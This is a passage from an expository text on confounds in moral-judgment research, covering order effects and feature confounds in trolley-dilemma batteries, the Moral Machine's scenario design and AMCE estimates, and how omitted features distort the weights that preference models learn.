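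Approval will be 60% for the trains and 44% for the boats. The principle "you may divert a danger on land but not at sea" then matches the majority verdict in all twenty cases, although nobody in this population believes it. If the data set doesn't record each case's position, a learner can't discover the real cause.

Giving each participant a separate random order solves this problem. About half of the participants will see any given case after the footbridge, so approval averages 52% for both trains and boats. Shuffling the cases once and using that order for everyone doesn't solve it, because some cases will still come after the footbridge for every participant.

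However, randomizing doesn't restore the verdicts people would have given to each case alone. Approval is still 8 points too low. If it had started at 57%, it would have fallen to 49%, and the majority verdict on all twenty cases would have changed to "wrong".

The real data show a similar pattern. Averaged across Wiegmann and colleagues' two orders, the switch gets a rating of 3.38, just below the middle of the scale, compared with 4.45 from people who judged it alone. The gap between the switch and the push falls from 2.50 points to 1.22. The comparison is rough because the people who judged one case came from a separate sample, but there is no reason to expect averaging to cancel the order effect when nearly all the influence runs from the push to the switch. Only each person's first verdict is free of carry-over from earlier cases.

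The majority verdicts in this experiment would also support different principles depending on how the cases were presented. With the push first, most people rejected each of the five acts, which fits the principle "never kill an innocent person to save others". With the switch first, most people accepted three, and the majority verdict on a fourth, Trap, depended on one person's answer. Among people who judged only one case, a majority accepted each act except the push.

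Randomizing case order across participants helps even less when the goal is to model one person's morality, because that person sees the cases in only one order. A participant who gets the footbridge case early may look like a strict opponent of killing, but might have looked like a believer in double effect if the switch case had come first.

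## Features that vary together in trolley batteries

Randomizing the order of cases removes the link between a case's position and its content, but it can't separate two features that an author wrote into the same stories. The best-documented example is the battery that introduced trolley-style dilemmas to neuroscience. Researchers reused it for years, and one of its main results turned out to come from a few badly written items.

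### Sorting sixty dilemmas

Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, wanted to know whether the footbridge case provokes more emotion than the switch case, and whether this explains why people reject the push. Brain scans are too noisy for a comparison of just two dilemmas, so they needed one group of dilemmas resembling the footbridge and another resembling the switch. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, later explained that the team had to guess which features of the two cases mattered.

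Their battery had 60 dilemmas, some of them non-moral, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. Two coders classified a moral dilemma as "personal" if the action was likely to cause serious bodily harm, the harm would fall on a particular person or on members of a particular group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. They classified all other moral dilemmas as "impersonal".

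The impersonal group was therefore a mix of all the remaining cases. It contained the switch case, where the agent deflects a threat, but also a case about keeping the money from a lost wallet, where nobody gets hurt. The personal group included the footbridge, a case of stealing one person's organs to save five others, and a case of throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. People might judge the two groups differently because of any of the three criteria. Comparing organ theft with a kept wallet also reveals very little about the difference between pushing a man and throwing a switch.

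The coders' questions did not control for several other features that differed between the groups. Pushing the man and stealing the organs both use the victim as a means, but turning the trolley does not. Someone who throws passengers off a lifeboat may be saving their own life, and the passengers might have drowned anyway, but neither is true on the footbridge. Moore and colleagues later pointed out that the personal dilemmas were also longer and more complex. A plan to stop a trolley with a man's body is also less believable than a plan to turn it with a switch.

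Greene and colleagues called their distinction a "first cut" and identified one confound themselves. They expected people who approve of a personal harm to answer slowly, because they must overcome an emotional reaction. But most people reject the push in the footbridge case, so approval might be slow because it is an unusual answer. So for their second experiment, they added personal dilemmas in which most people approve of the harm. In one, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of people in hiding unless you smother your crying baby. Approval in these cases still took longer than rejection in cases like the footbridge.

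This result counts against the explanation based on unusual answers, but the new dilemma differs from the footbridge in other ways. Smothering the baby saves your own life, and the baby would die in any case. Both features make people more willing to approve of a killing, so they may be why most people approved of the smothering.

### The response-time dispute

In the second experiment, the nine participants took significantly longer to answer "appropriate" than "inappropriate" when they judged personal dilemmas. The difference was not significant for impersonal or non-moral dilemmas. Greene and colleagues saw this as evidence that emotion interferes with approval. Their account grew into the dual-process theory, which holds that automatic emotional reactions lead people to reject killing one person to save several, while slower, controlled reasoning leads them to approve of it.

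McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, examined the response times dilemma by dilemma. The effect disappeared when they removed every dilemma in which fewer than 5% of people had approved of the action. It had come from several personal dilemmas in which the harm brought no compelling benefit. People rejected these quickly, which lowered the average time for "inappropriate" responses.

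Suppose a battery has 20 personal dilemmas. In 15 of them, half of the participants approve and half disapprove, and both answers take 7 seconds. In the other five, the harm is pointless and everyone rejects it in 4 seconds. "Appropriate" answers then average 7 seconds and "inappropriate" answers average 5.8. Approving doesn't take longer than disapproving in any of these dilemmas, so the 1.2-second gap comes from the mix of dilemmas, though it looks like a fact about moral reasoning.

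Greene accepted the reanalysis and called the original effect an artifact. Liane Young had already shown him a similar one. But he argued that the dual-process theory didn't depend on the personal/impersonal distinction. The theory holds that something about the footbridge case causes a strong emotional reaction. The trigger could be physical contact, intention, directness or something else, so the theory could be right even if the distinction was completely wrong.

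This is a fair point about the logic, but those data still don't support the theory. Greene acknowledged that the theory has to explain why approval isn't slower in dilemmas with a real conflict, whatever those dilemmas are called. For this he relied on newer evidence, especially a 2008 experiment that used only dilemmas with a clear benefit and divided opinions. Doing a second task at the same time slowed participants' approvals but not their rejections. Pointless harms can't have produced this result, because the experiment didn't include any.

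That experiment did not compare personal with impersonal dilemmas, so it could not show whether the distinction was valid. Moore and colleagues defended the distinction in 2011 with a different set of items. They had written 24 scenarios in which killing one person saves several others, each with two endings. In one ending the agent did the harm in a fairly direct, physical way, and in the other by less direct means. The two endings differed in length by no more than about two words, and each participant saw only one of them. A strange scenario would therefore appear in both the personal and the impersonal group.

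People approved less often of the direct killings (*p* = 0.02, counting each version of a dilemma as one observation). Moore and colleagues found the same in a new experiment with students at Princeton and in Hong Kong, and they also measured the effects of two other features. They reported each effect as partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a feature explains after setting aside the effects of the others. It was 0.25 for directness, 0.31 for whether the killing also saved the agent's own life, and 0.40 for whether the victim would have died anyway. So directness seems to matter, but it had the smallest effect of the three. If either of the other features had varied together with directness, it could easily have distorted or hidden the effect of directness.

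The response times are much harder to interpret. After McGuire and colleagues removed the suspect items, people took longer over personal dilemmas than over impersonal ones. In Moore and colleagues' matched set, people answered the personal dilemmas faster. Moore and colleagues found some support for the theory among the slowest answers, where people took longer to approve of a direct killing than to reject it. This difference was clear among the Princeton students but not statistically significant among those in Hong Kong.

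*Use of a Rasch model to predict response times to utilitarian moral dilemmas*, a study of five other data sets, suggests why these results vary so much. The model gives each person a score for how readily they approve of utilitarian actions and each dilemma a score for how hard it is to approve of. People are slowest when the two scores match, because they are then undecided, and "yes" and "no" take equally long. Otherwise, the answer that is less likely under the model takes longer. A battery will therefore tend to produce slow approvals if most people reject its actions, and slow rejections if most people accept them.

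The mix of participants should matter in the same way. In the 2008 data, Greene found that people who seldom approved of the killings took longer to approve than to disapprove, while the opposite was true of those who often approved.

### What matched pairs leave unmatched

Two endings to one story can still differ in several ways. In a rowboat dilemma from Moore and colleagues' set, the direct version has you throw a child out of the boat to make room for another. In the indirect version, you row away from a child you have no room to rescue. The versions therefore also differ in whether you kill a child or fail to save one. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will judge the two versions differently, even if they don't care about physical directness.

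Christensen and colleagues also report that the victim's death is a means in all of this set's personal dilemmas but in only half of its impersonal ones. At least one published pair is an exception. In a submarine dilemma, opening a hatch lets air through to the rest of the crew but crushes an unconscious man lying beneath it. The air would flow just as well without him, so by Thomson's test his death is a side effect in both versions. The imbalance may therefore be a little smaller than reported, but it would still lead a learner to confuse directness with harm as a means.

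Researchers have also meant different things by "personal". In 2001, Greene and colleagues called a dilemma personal if the agent would cause bodily harm to particular victims, and not by deflecting a threat. They later emphasized personal force, meaning that the agent's muscles produce the force that hits the victim. Christensen and colleagues object that this definition seems designed to preserve the old results. In their set, a dilemma is personal if the agent has to carry out the harm, rather than just start a process that ends in it.

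Caravita, De Silva and colleagues (2017), in *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking toward Moral Evaluations*, wrote eight pairs of milder dilemmas for schoolchildren and named physical contact as the only criterion separating the two versions. But in the personal versions, the child who acts touches, looks at or speaks to the victim, or does more than one of these. Children who object to these versions may be objecting to harm done face to face, and results from this set can't easily confirm or refute results from a set built on muscular force.

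### Four crossed factors

Christensen and colleagues rebuilt the battery from Greene's and Moore's sets. They kept 23 scenarios, each with a personal and an impersonal version, and also classified all 46 dilemmas by whether the agent's own life was at stake, whether the victim would have died anyway, and whether the death was a means or a side effect.

The revised texts are also more alike. The first three sentences are almost the same in both versions of a scenario, and the English dilemmas average 130 words in the personal group and 135 in the impersonal group. Theft and lying no longer appear, so every dilemma is about killing. Two dilemmas no longer include a promise that nobody would ever find out, because it could lead people to think about punishment instead of morality.

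In the set's validation study, 43 students answered the Spanish version on a scale from 1 ("No, I don't do it") to 7 ("Yes, I do it"). All four factors affected their answers.

| Factor | Less willing | More willing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent does the harm | Personal: 4.07 | Impersonal: 4.72 | 0.65 |
| Whether the victim would die anyway | No: 4.15 | Yes: 4.63 | 0.48 |
| Role of the death | Means: 4.24 | Side effect: 4.55 | 0.31 |
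| Whether the agent's own life is at stake | No: 4.28 | Yes: 4.51 | 0.23 |

In this study, unlike in the experiment by Moore and colleagues, how the agent does the harm makes the largest difference. The two studies used different dilemmas, questions and measures of effect size, so we can learn little from either ranking of the features about which one matters most in general.

The effect of personal harm also depended on whether the death was a means or a side effect. People were 0.85 points less willing to do personal than impersonal harm when the death was a means, but only 0.45 points less willing when it was a side effect. A battery made up mostly of harm as a means will therefore give a much larger estimate of the effect of personal harm than one made up mostly of side effects, even if both are otherwise perfectly balanced. "Personal harm is worse" is true of the averages in both batteries,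 but it leaves out this dependence.

The effect of using someone as a means was even less stable. When only other people's lives were at stake, participants were 0.81 points less willing to use a death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. When the agent's own life was also at stake, they were slightly more willing to use it as a means. This reversal isn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, but the original difference clearly disappeared or reversed. Only half of the battery would therefore appear to support a rule against using people as a means.

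The new set also has some imbalances. Because Christensen and colleagues had to work with existing scenarios, harm is a means in 16 of the 23 personal dilemmas but only 12 of the 23 impersonal ones. The averages in the table correct for this by giving means and side effects equal weight. Comparing all 23 personal dilemmas with all 23 impersonal ones would give a gap of roughly 0.75 points instead of 0.65. The number of people saved also varies, from five to thousands, and the validation didn't include an analysis of its effect.

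With this set, approval took no longer than disapproval, in personal or impersonal dilemmas. The one difference in response times was an artifact of question length. In the side-effect dilemmas, half of the participants got a question with an added clause that spelled out how the victim would die. They took 6.4 seconds to answer these questions and 5.1 seconds to answer the ones about harm as a means. Participants without the extra clause took 5.3 seconds for both. The extra reading is a likelier explanation for the first group's slower answers than greater moral deliberation about side effects, which that group's data alone might have suggested.

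Another 62 students rated each dilemma for emotional arousal on a seven-point scale. Personal dilemmas scored only 0.09 points higher than impersonal ones, but dilemmas that threatened the agent's own life scored 0.32 points higher than the rest. If a battery doesn't control for self-interest, its author could easily mistake the emotional effect of a threat to the agent for an effect of personal harm.

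### Facts that readers add

A battery can cross all its written features and still contain a confound, because readers also infer unstated facts. The political scientists Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey discussed this problem for survey experiments in 2018. Describing an imaginary country as a democracy also changes respondents' beliefs about where it is, so their answers may reflect the location rather than the political system. Two versions of a description are "information equivalent" if changing the feature under study leaves readers' beliefs about the background facts unchanged.

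The switch and the footbridge fail this test, since readers in Shou and colleagues' study thought the push was less likely to work than the switch. Someone who doubts that a heavy man would stop a trolley is judging a case in which six people may well die, rather than the case as written.

Suppose that everyone accepts killing one person if they think the plan will probably save five, and that nobody cares whether the agent pushes someone or throws a switch. If 10% of readers doubt the switch plan will work and 40% doubt the push plan will, approval will be 90% for the switch and 60% for the push. A learner will infer that pushing is worse. Writing 20 matched pairs won't help if the push plan seems less reliable in each of them. The 30-point gap appears even though most readers believe the text in both cases.

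Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, tested what the scenario contributes by removing it. They gave 334 French psychology students the footbridge case and two other dilemmas about killing one person to save five. Half of the students read the usual scenario. The other half saw only the questions, which still described the push, the trolley and the five workmen but left out that pushing was the only way to save the five and that the five would definitely survive.

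The scenario made no detectable difference to how appropriate people thought the action was, but it raised how willing they said they were to act by 0.50 points on a six-point scale. People who read it also found the plan somewhat more plausible, which statistically accounted for only 0.08 of the 0.50 points. Even that share is uncertain, because participants rated the plan's plausibility after giving their answers. Some may have called it plausible because they had just said they would carry it out.

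Participants in Carron and colleagues' study gave low plausibility ratings overall. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the likelihood that the action would save the five at 3.78 on average, and the plausibility that there was no better alternative at only 2.57. Many of them apparently thought that a person on a real footbridge could try something else first. Someone who thinks this can reject the push without holding any principle against using people as a means.

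These findings are somewhat reassuring for researchers who ask whether an act is appropriate, at least in dilemmas like these three, which all involved direct physical harm. They are more worrying for the rebuilt battery, which asks people what they would do. Christensen and colleagues also removed the phrase "the only way" from the dilemmas, where it had appeared inconsistently, and suggested ruling out alternatives once, in the general instructions. This makes the texts more uniform, but readers may forget a general instruction by the twentieth dilemma. The validation recorded emotions, choices and response times, but not whether readers believed the plans would work, so doubts about the plans could explain some of the 0.65-point difference between personal and impersonal harm.

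## Features that vary together in the Moral Machine

Because people wrote the trolley dilemmas by hand, a threat to the agent's own life appears more often in some types of story than in others. In the Moral Machine, a program draws characters at random, within constraints, and places them inside or in front of a driverless car whose brakes have failed. Awad and colleagues published the constraints, so we can work out which features vary together without looking at the verdicts.

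### How the program builds a scenario

The Moral Machine has 20 characters: a man and a woman, a boy and a girl, an elderly man and woman, a large man and woman, male and female versions of an athlete, an executive and a doctor, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

Each session has 13 scenarios. Two come from each of six blocks, and one is completely random, with any characters in any numbers on either side. In every block except the one about numbers, the program picks a group size from one to five, draws that many pairs of opposing characters, and puts the two members of each pair on opposite sides.

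| Block | Who faces whom | What stays the same on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | A female character and her male counterpart, such as two doctors | Group size, age, build, occupation |
| Age | A child, an adult or an elderly person and someone from another of these age groups | Group size, sex |
| Fitness | A large person, an ordinary adult or an athlete and someone from another of these groups | Group size, sex |
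| Social value | A character of lower and one of higher perceived social value | Group size |
| Species | A dog or cat and any of the 18 humans | Group size |
| Number | A group and the same group with one to four extra characters | The shared characters |

The program then adds three attributes to each scenario: which group dies if the car stays on course and which if it swerves, whether the choice is between passengers and pedestrians or between two groups of pedestrians, and whether pedestrians cross on a green signal, on a red signal or with no signal. This gives 18 versions of every scenario. The program draws these attributes independently of who the characters are, so women are no more likely than men to cross on red.

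The gender, age and fitness blocks are carefully built. A boy can be compared with a man or an elderly man but never with a woman, so a preference for sparing women can't be mistaken for a preference for sparing the young.

Some rival principles are still hard to separate. All the unfit characters are large, so we can't tell from the fitness block whether players dislike unfit people or fat people. In the age block, "young" means "younger", so an adult counts as young when facing an elderly person and as old when facing a child. The AMCE of 0.49 for age therefore combines three different comparisons. If players always spared the younger side, "save children" would correctly predict their choices in the four of six possible pairings that include a child. Only the two pairings of an adult with an elderly person would show that "save the younger side" is the better principle, because "save children"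 makes no prediction there.

### Saving the side with more women

The social-value block has three levels. The homeless person and the criminal are at the bottom, the ordinary man and woman are in the middle, and the pregnant woman, the two executives and the two doctors are at the top. Awad and colleagues stress that these levels reflect common perceptions, which they don't endorse. The program draws two characters from different levels, which allows 24 pairings, and doesn't match them by sex.

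In the principle "save the side with more named women", a named woman is any character whose label says she is female. The results below are for one character on each side, with all 24 pairings equally likely.

| Pairing | Pairs | More named women on the higher-status side | More on the lower-status side | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom and middle | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom and top | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
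| Middle and top | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 11 | 2 | 11 |

If players always favored the higher-status character and ignored sex, this principle would have 54% coverage (13 of 24 pairs) and 85% accuracy (11 of 13).

Without the pregnant woman, who has no male counterpart, the accuracy would still be 80%. Most of the problem comes from the homeless person and the criminal, whose labels don't mention sex. Any named woman or man who faces one of them is on the higher-status side, so "Save the side with more named men" also does better than chance, with 46% coverage and 73% accuracy. A learner could return either principle, depending on which one it tested.

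Larger groups make this worse. With five independently drawn pairs, the women principle reaches about 89% coverage and 94% accuracy, because the other pairs outweigh the occasional one that contradicts it.

The confound also works in the other direction, making a preference for saving named women look like a preference for status. Players who cared only about saving named women, and tossed a coin when both sides had the same number of them, would spare the higher-status character in 69% of the one-against-one pairings.

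### What the published estimates avoid

Awad and colleagues estimated the effect of sex from the gender block alone, where a female executive is always paired with a male executive, so status can't confound the estimate.

Their estimate for status is less well protected against confounding. Sixteen of the 24 pairings include a criminal, a doctor or a pregnant woman, each of whom raises a moral consideration other than status. People may think that a criminal deserves less protection, that a doctor could treat the injured, or that a pregnant woman counts as two lives. Awad and colleagues dropped these characters from the main analysis, which they describe as a comparison of homeless people with executives, and report that including them gives a similar result. A single doctor or criminal excludes the whole scenario, leaving few large groups, so the published status effect mostly describes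 crashes with one or two people on each side.

Dropping those characters still leaves sex as a confound, because the homeless person's sex isn't specified. Players who cared only about sparing explicitly female characters would spare the executive over the homeless person 75% of the time, since they would always choose the female executive and would choose at random when the executive was male. Such players would treat male executives and homeless people alike, but in Awad and colleagues' separate estimates for each character, male executives ranked above homeless people, both within this block and in the random scenarios. So status, or something close to it, seems to matter to players, though the estimated size of the effect may be wrong.

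A learner that pools the blocks loses the protection against confounds that separate analyses provide. In the species block, every named woman faces an animal. If players always save the human, the rule "save the side with more named women" makes no prediction for 56% of one-against-one pairings and predicts the rest correctly. "Save the criminal" is also correct whenever it applies, which is in one pairing out of 18. In the number block, the larger group contains everyone in the smaller one, so it can never have fewer women.

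A rough estimate assumes players who always save humans over pets, higher status over lower, and more characters over fewer, but who are indifferent to sex. It also assumes that the six blocks have equal weight and that each side has one character, except in the number block, where one faces two. Under these assumptions, the women principle has about 40% coverage and 76% accuracy overall. Its accuracy is 50% in the gender block, the only block where the program tests it fairly.

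### Combinations that never occur

Passengers can't jaywalk, so the program never assigns them a crossing signal. The design therefore lacks some combinations of features, and everyone who crosses on red is a pedestrian.

Suppose players have no preference between passengers and pedestrians. They spare pedestrians half the time when the signal is green or there is no signal, but only 30% of the time when the pedestrians cross on red. If half of the scenarios with passengers have no signal, a quarter have a green one and a quarter have a red one, they will spare the pedestrians 45% of the time and the passengers 55%. A simple comparison would show a 10-point preference for passengers, all of which comes from the red lights.

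Awad and colleagues corrected for this by conditioning: they compared two levels of an attribute only where the other attribute allows both. They compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenarios without signals, where the imaginary players would score 50% each, and legal with illegal crossing only in scenarios with pedestrians on both sides. This removes the bias but narrows what each estimate covers. The AMCE for crossing legally describes how players choose between two groups of pedestrians, and it might be different when players weigh a jaywalker's life against a passenger's.

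The program also excludes some pairings of options. It never offers a choice between two groups of passengers, since that would require a second car, and one option is always to stay on course and the other to swerve.

The program also shows scenarios without signals more often than scenarios with them, which shifts the average of any effect that depends on the signals. For example, players might spare fit people over large people by 20 points when there is no signal and by only 5 points when there is a green or red one. The average effect would then be 14 points if 60% of scenarios have no signal, but 10 points if the three conditions are equally common.

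Awad and colleagues thought it indefensible to base the averages on the program's frequencies, because they don't match real traffic. They weighted each observation by the inverse of the probability that the program would produce its signal condition, so observations from rarer conditions counted for more. They also checked that the program had produced the intended proportions, and weighting by the actual proportions gave very similar estimates.

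The correction is sound, and the weighted AMCE has a clearer meaning than the unweighted one because it estimates what players would do if each signal condition were equally common. But equal shares don't match real traffic either. A principle for actual roads would need different weights, which might give a different effect size from the same verdicts.

Later users of the data can easily reintroduce unequal frequencies by removing duplicate scenarios before training a model. Each session has two scenarios from each block, so players answer gender and number scenarios equally often. But the gender block has only 791 possible combinations of characters, or 14,238 scenarios once the 18 versions are included, while the number block has about 21 million. After duplicates are removed, at most 14,238 gender scenarios would remain, alongside probably well over a million from the number block. Very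 little of the training data would then separate the effect of sex from that of other features.

### Like against like

Until late in the project, the program always set opposites against each other: women against men, humans against pets, younger people against older ones. Awad and colleagues then added a small proportion of scenarios with similar groups on both sides, but left them out of the main results. They expected that including these scenarios with equal weight would halve the AMCEs for species, age, fitness, gender and social status.

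For age, for example, the AMCE is 0.49. Since one of the two groups must be spared, players spare the younger group 74.5% of the time and the older group 25.5%. If half of the groups of each age instead faced a group of the same age, the average survival rate in those scenarios would be 50%, because one of the two groups has to die. The overall rate would fall to 62.25% for younger groups and rise to 37.75% for older ones. The difference would shrink from 49 points to 24.5, even though every player's attitude to age stayed the same.

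Awad and colleagues expected the effects of swerving, of being a passenger and of crossing legally to increase, because players who face two similar groups have little else to base their choice on. The effect of the number of characters would stay the same, since that block can't include equal groups. Legal crossing ranks just below age in the published results, so it could well overtake age in the new mix.

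The researchers left out the new scenarios to keep the nine effects comparable, which seems reasonable, but it means that an AMCE partly reflects which scenarios they chose to analyze. A ranked list of principles based on the nine AMCEs, with age near the top, would depend on the decision to leave out scenarios in which both groups are young or both are old.

### The missing third answer

Every Moral Machine player has to choose a group to save. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this makes the game insensitive to a principle many people hold, that cars should ignore personal features.

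Researchers randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to one of two questionnaires. Both asked directly how driverless cars should treat various groups, one feature at a time. One questionnaire offered two answers, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The other added a third answer, treating both groups equally. When given two answers, 87.7% of people chose to save women, but when given three, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally.

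Bigman and Gray considered their two-answer results a close match for the Moral Machine's. People preferred to spare women in both, but the preference was very strong in Bigman and Gray's results, at 87.7%, while Awad and colleagues count it among their weak ones. The difference may arise because a question that mentions only men and women gives people nothing else to base an answer on, whereas a Moral Machine player can also consider the signals or whether the car swerves.

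Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording of the third answer. The first two answers mention killing and the third doesn't, which makes the third more attractive. They pointed out that the third answer's policy could also be described as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues noted that support for equal treatment had dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Some of this drop may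 be due to the sample, as the second study used a different online panel and had no British participants. Wording probably inflated the first results, but its effect would have to be much larger than this drop to explain majorities of around 90%.

The reply also argues that players could have expressed equality by ignoring a feature, and that if millions had ignored age, its AMCE would have been close to zero. This is correct, but an AMCE of 0.49 is still compatible with many players having ignored age. If 49% of players always favored the younger group and the other 51% ignored age, the AMCE would be 0.49.

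About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment of children and elderly people. If 80% of Moral Machine choices had ignored age, the AMCE could not have exceeded 0.20. Unless the two samples were very different, many people who say that cars should ignore age must use it themselves when they have to choose. Someone can think that cars shouldn't sort people by age and, without being inconsistent, use age to break a tie that the game forces on them.

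Awad and colleagues also collected unpublished data from sliders that players could set after a session, one for each of the nine factors, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, there were still strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, younger people and lawful pedestrians. The most common setting was equal treatment for sex, fitness, swerving and being a passenger, on which players' preferences in the game had been weak. The only clear mismatch was on status, where players had favored high-status characters in the game but most often set the slider to equal treatment.

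These data are less independent of the game than they look, because each slider started at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on the choices the player had just made. Only about a third of these players moved at least one of the nine sliders, and anyone who left a slider alone or only nudged it would automatically confirm the game's result. Awad and colleagues also looked separately at players who had moved each slider and found the same pattern, but a starting point can also influence people who move away from it. The result for status is the most convincing, because players had to move away from the starting point to produce it.

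Forced choices also obscure the difference between indifference and disagreement. An AMCE of zero for sex could mean that everyone ignores sex, or that half of the players always save women and the other half always save men. The principle "ignore sex" would fit the first population well but would not describe anyone in the second.

### Icons, drawings and animations

Moral Machine players see small icons and can press a button to read a description of the characters and the crash. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among players who read the description and concluded that their published effects may be too small. Players chose whether to press the button, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

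If some players misread the icons, the errors probably affected some comparisons more than others. A dog is presumably easier to tell from a child than an executive is from an ordinary man. Confusion would then shrink the effect of status more than the effect of species, and part of the difference between them would come from how clear the drawings were. Phone users, who saw smaller characters and only one outcome at a time, gave somewhat different results from desktop users, though every effect had the same direction. The three groups of countries that Awad and colleagues identified by their moral preferences also appeared among players who relied only on the pictures, so translated text probably didn't create them.

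Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, compared two formats more directly. They showed traffic scenarios to 103 students as black-and-white schematic drawings and to 101 others as 3D animations. Both groups also read a short text. The students rated the relevance of ten considerations, such as physical harm and legality, on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than choosing whom to save.

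In scenarios with a high risk of harm, the average rating for the pedestrian's moral responsibility was 3.55 with animations and 3.12 with drawings. In scenarios with little risk, concern for damage to the car was about 0.7 points lower with animations. Gros and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a shift towards utilitarian thinking, with more attention to reducing harm. Some results do not fit this interpretation. Students who saw animations also gave more weight to social status, and in the high-risk scenarios they rated damage to the car slightly higher on average.

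The animations may have changed how risky students thought the scenarios were. Among those who saw drawings, 60% correctly classified the low-risk scenarios, compared with 50% of those who saw animations. A student who thinks a collision is likely has good reason to care less about the car's paintwork, so the different ratings needn't reflect different values.

This experiment can't show which aspect of the animations mattered, because they added movement, color, depth and background detail together. The researchers also tested the two groups about a year apart instead of randomly assigning students to a format. Gros (2025) later used text scenarios and recommended comparing text with visual and immersive formats.

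## How models that weigh scenario features absorb a confound

Many preference models receive only a list of coded features, such as "two women, one dog, red signal", whether people saw drawings, animations or text. The model can attribute verdicts only to the features chosen for that list. If a feature that influenced people is missing, its influence shows up in the weights of listed features that vary with it.

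### From values to choices

A standard model gives each character a weight, called a utility, and adds up the weights on each side. If *L* is the total for the left side and *R* the total for the right, the logistic choice rule gives the probability of saving the left side:

P(save left) = 1 / (1 + e^(R − L))

When the two sides have equal totals, the model predicts a 50% chance of choosing the left side. This rises to 73% if the left side leads by 1, and to 88% if it leads by 2. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

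Researchers can also give weights to more abstract features. Kim and colleagues did this with Moral Machine data, and *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) applied their approach to a German experiment in which people drove a virtual car towards human figures. Sivill's model predicted 82% of choices using features such as "elderly", "infancy" and "self-preservation". But all the figures were male and the only child was a young boy, so we can't tell from the data whether the weight for "infancy" would also apply to girls.

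Kim and colleagues' model also estimates how weights correlate across people. If people who value children highly tend to value the elderly highly too, the model can estimate one weight from the other. This helps when each person has answered only a few questions, but it can also make someone's weight for a feature look well supported when their own answers barely tested that feature. Sivill stresses that results from such models hold only under the models' assumptions.

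### The weight of a missing feature

The effect of leaving out a feature is easiest to calculate in a linear model, which adds the weights directly to the probability of an answer. Suppose two features influence verdicts and the researcher codes only one. Then:

fitted weight = true weight of the coded feature + (true weight of the missing feature × association)

The association is the share of cases with the coded feature that also have the missing feature, minus the share of cases without the coded feature that have the missing feature.

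In the set of 100 vignettes, grammatical person had no effect on the first population's verdicts, so its true weight is 0. Harm as a means raised the probability of a "wrong" verdict from 10% to 90%, so its true weight is 0.8. Means cases made up 48 of the 50 second-person vignettes and 2 of the 50 third-person ones, so the association between the two features is 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. If the researcher codes only grammatical person, its fitted weight is 0 + 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. This equals the difference in the raw verdicts, since people answer "wrong" to 86.8% of second-person cases and 13.2% of third-person cases.

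Crossing the features evenly would reduce the association to 0, and the pronoun's weight along with it.

The same formula applies when the pronoun is the omitted feature. In the second population, which reacted only to grammatical person, the pronoun's true weight is about 0.87. A researcher who codes only harm as a means will give that feature a weight of 0.87 × 0.92, or about 0.80, although this population did not react to it. A missing feature can also hide a real effect. If the coded feature has a true weight of 0.2, the missing one has a weight of −0.25 and the association is 0.8, the fitted weight is 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8, or zero.

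For the logistic rule, the formula is only approximate. When the true weight of harm as a means is 4.39, the formula predicts a weight of 4.04 for the pronoun. The fitted weight is 3.77, which still makes the pronoun look like a major influence on moral judgment.

Coding both features gives the right weights on average, but the estimates depend on the four vignettes in which one feature appears without the other. If every vignette has its own oddities, the uncertainty about each weight is about two and a half times as large as in an evenly crossed set of the same size. An evenly crossed set of only 15 vignettes would give about the same uncertainty.

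Many learners also penalize large weights to avoid fitting noise. A common penalty grows with the square of each weight, so it is smaller when a weight is split between two correlated features than when one feature gets all of it. Suppose the penalty is mild and reduces the weight of harm as a means only from 0.80 to 0.73 in the evenly crossed set. With the same penalty in the original set, the learner gives harm as a means a weight of 0.56 and the pronoun 0.20, even though the true cause is on the list.

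### Why an AMCE depends on the design

When a program draws each attribute independently, the association is zero and this bias disappears. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) still depends on the design if one attribute changes the effect of another. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) show in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that the AMCE shifts by the size of this interaction multiplied by the change in how often each combination of attributes appears.

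In Christensen and colleagues' dilemmas, for example, personal harm had a larger effect when the death was a means to an end. The average effect of personal harm is 0.65 points if the death is a means in half of the dilemmas, but 0.81 points if it is a means in nine out of ten.

De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Ono and Burden, who asked 1,583 people to choose between imaginary politicians. Each politician had 13 attributes, and every level of an attribute was equally likely. Two-thirds of the imaginary Republicans were therefore neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of the 296 real Republican legislators. Being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by only 0.09 percentage points. When the other attributes were distributed as they are among real legislators, being a woman raised a Democrat's chance by 5.69 points and lowered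 a Republican's by 1.98. The estimates for presidential candidates changed little, because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes.

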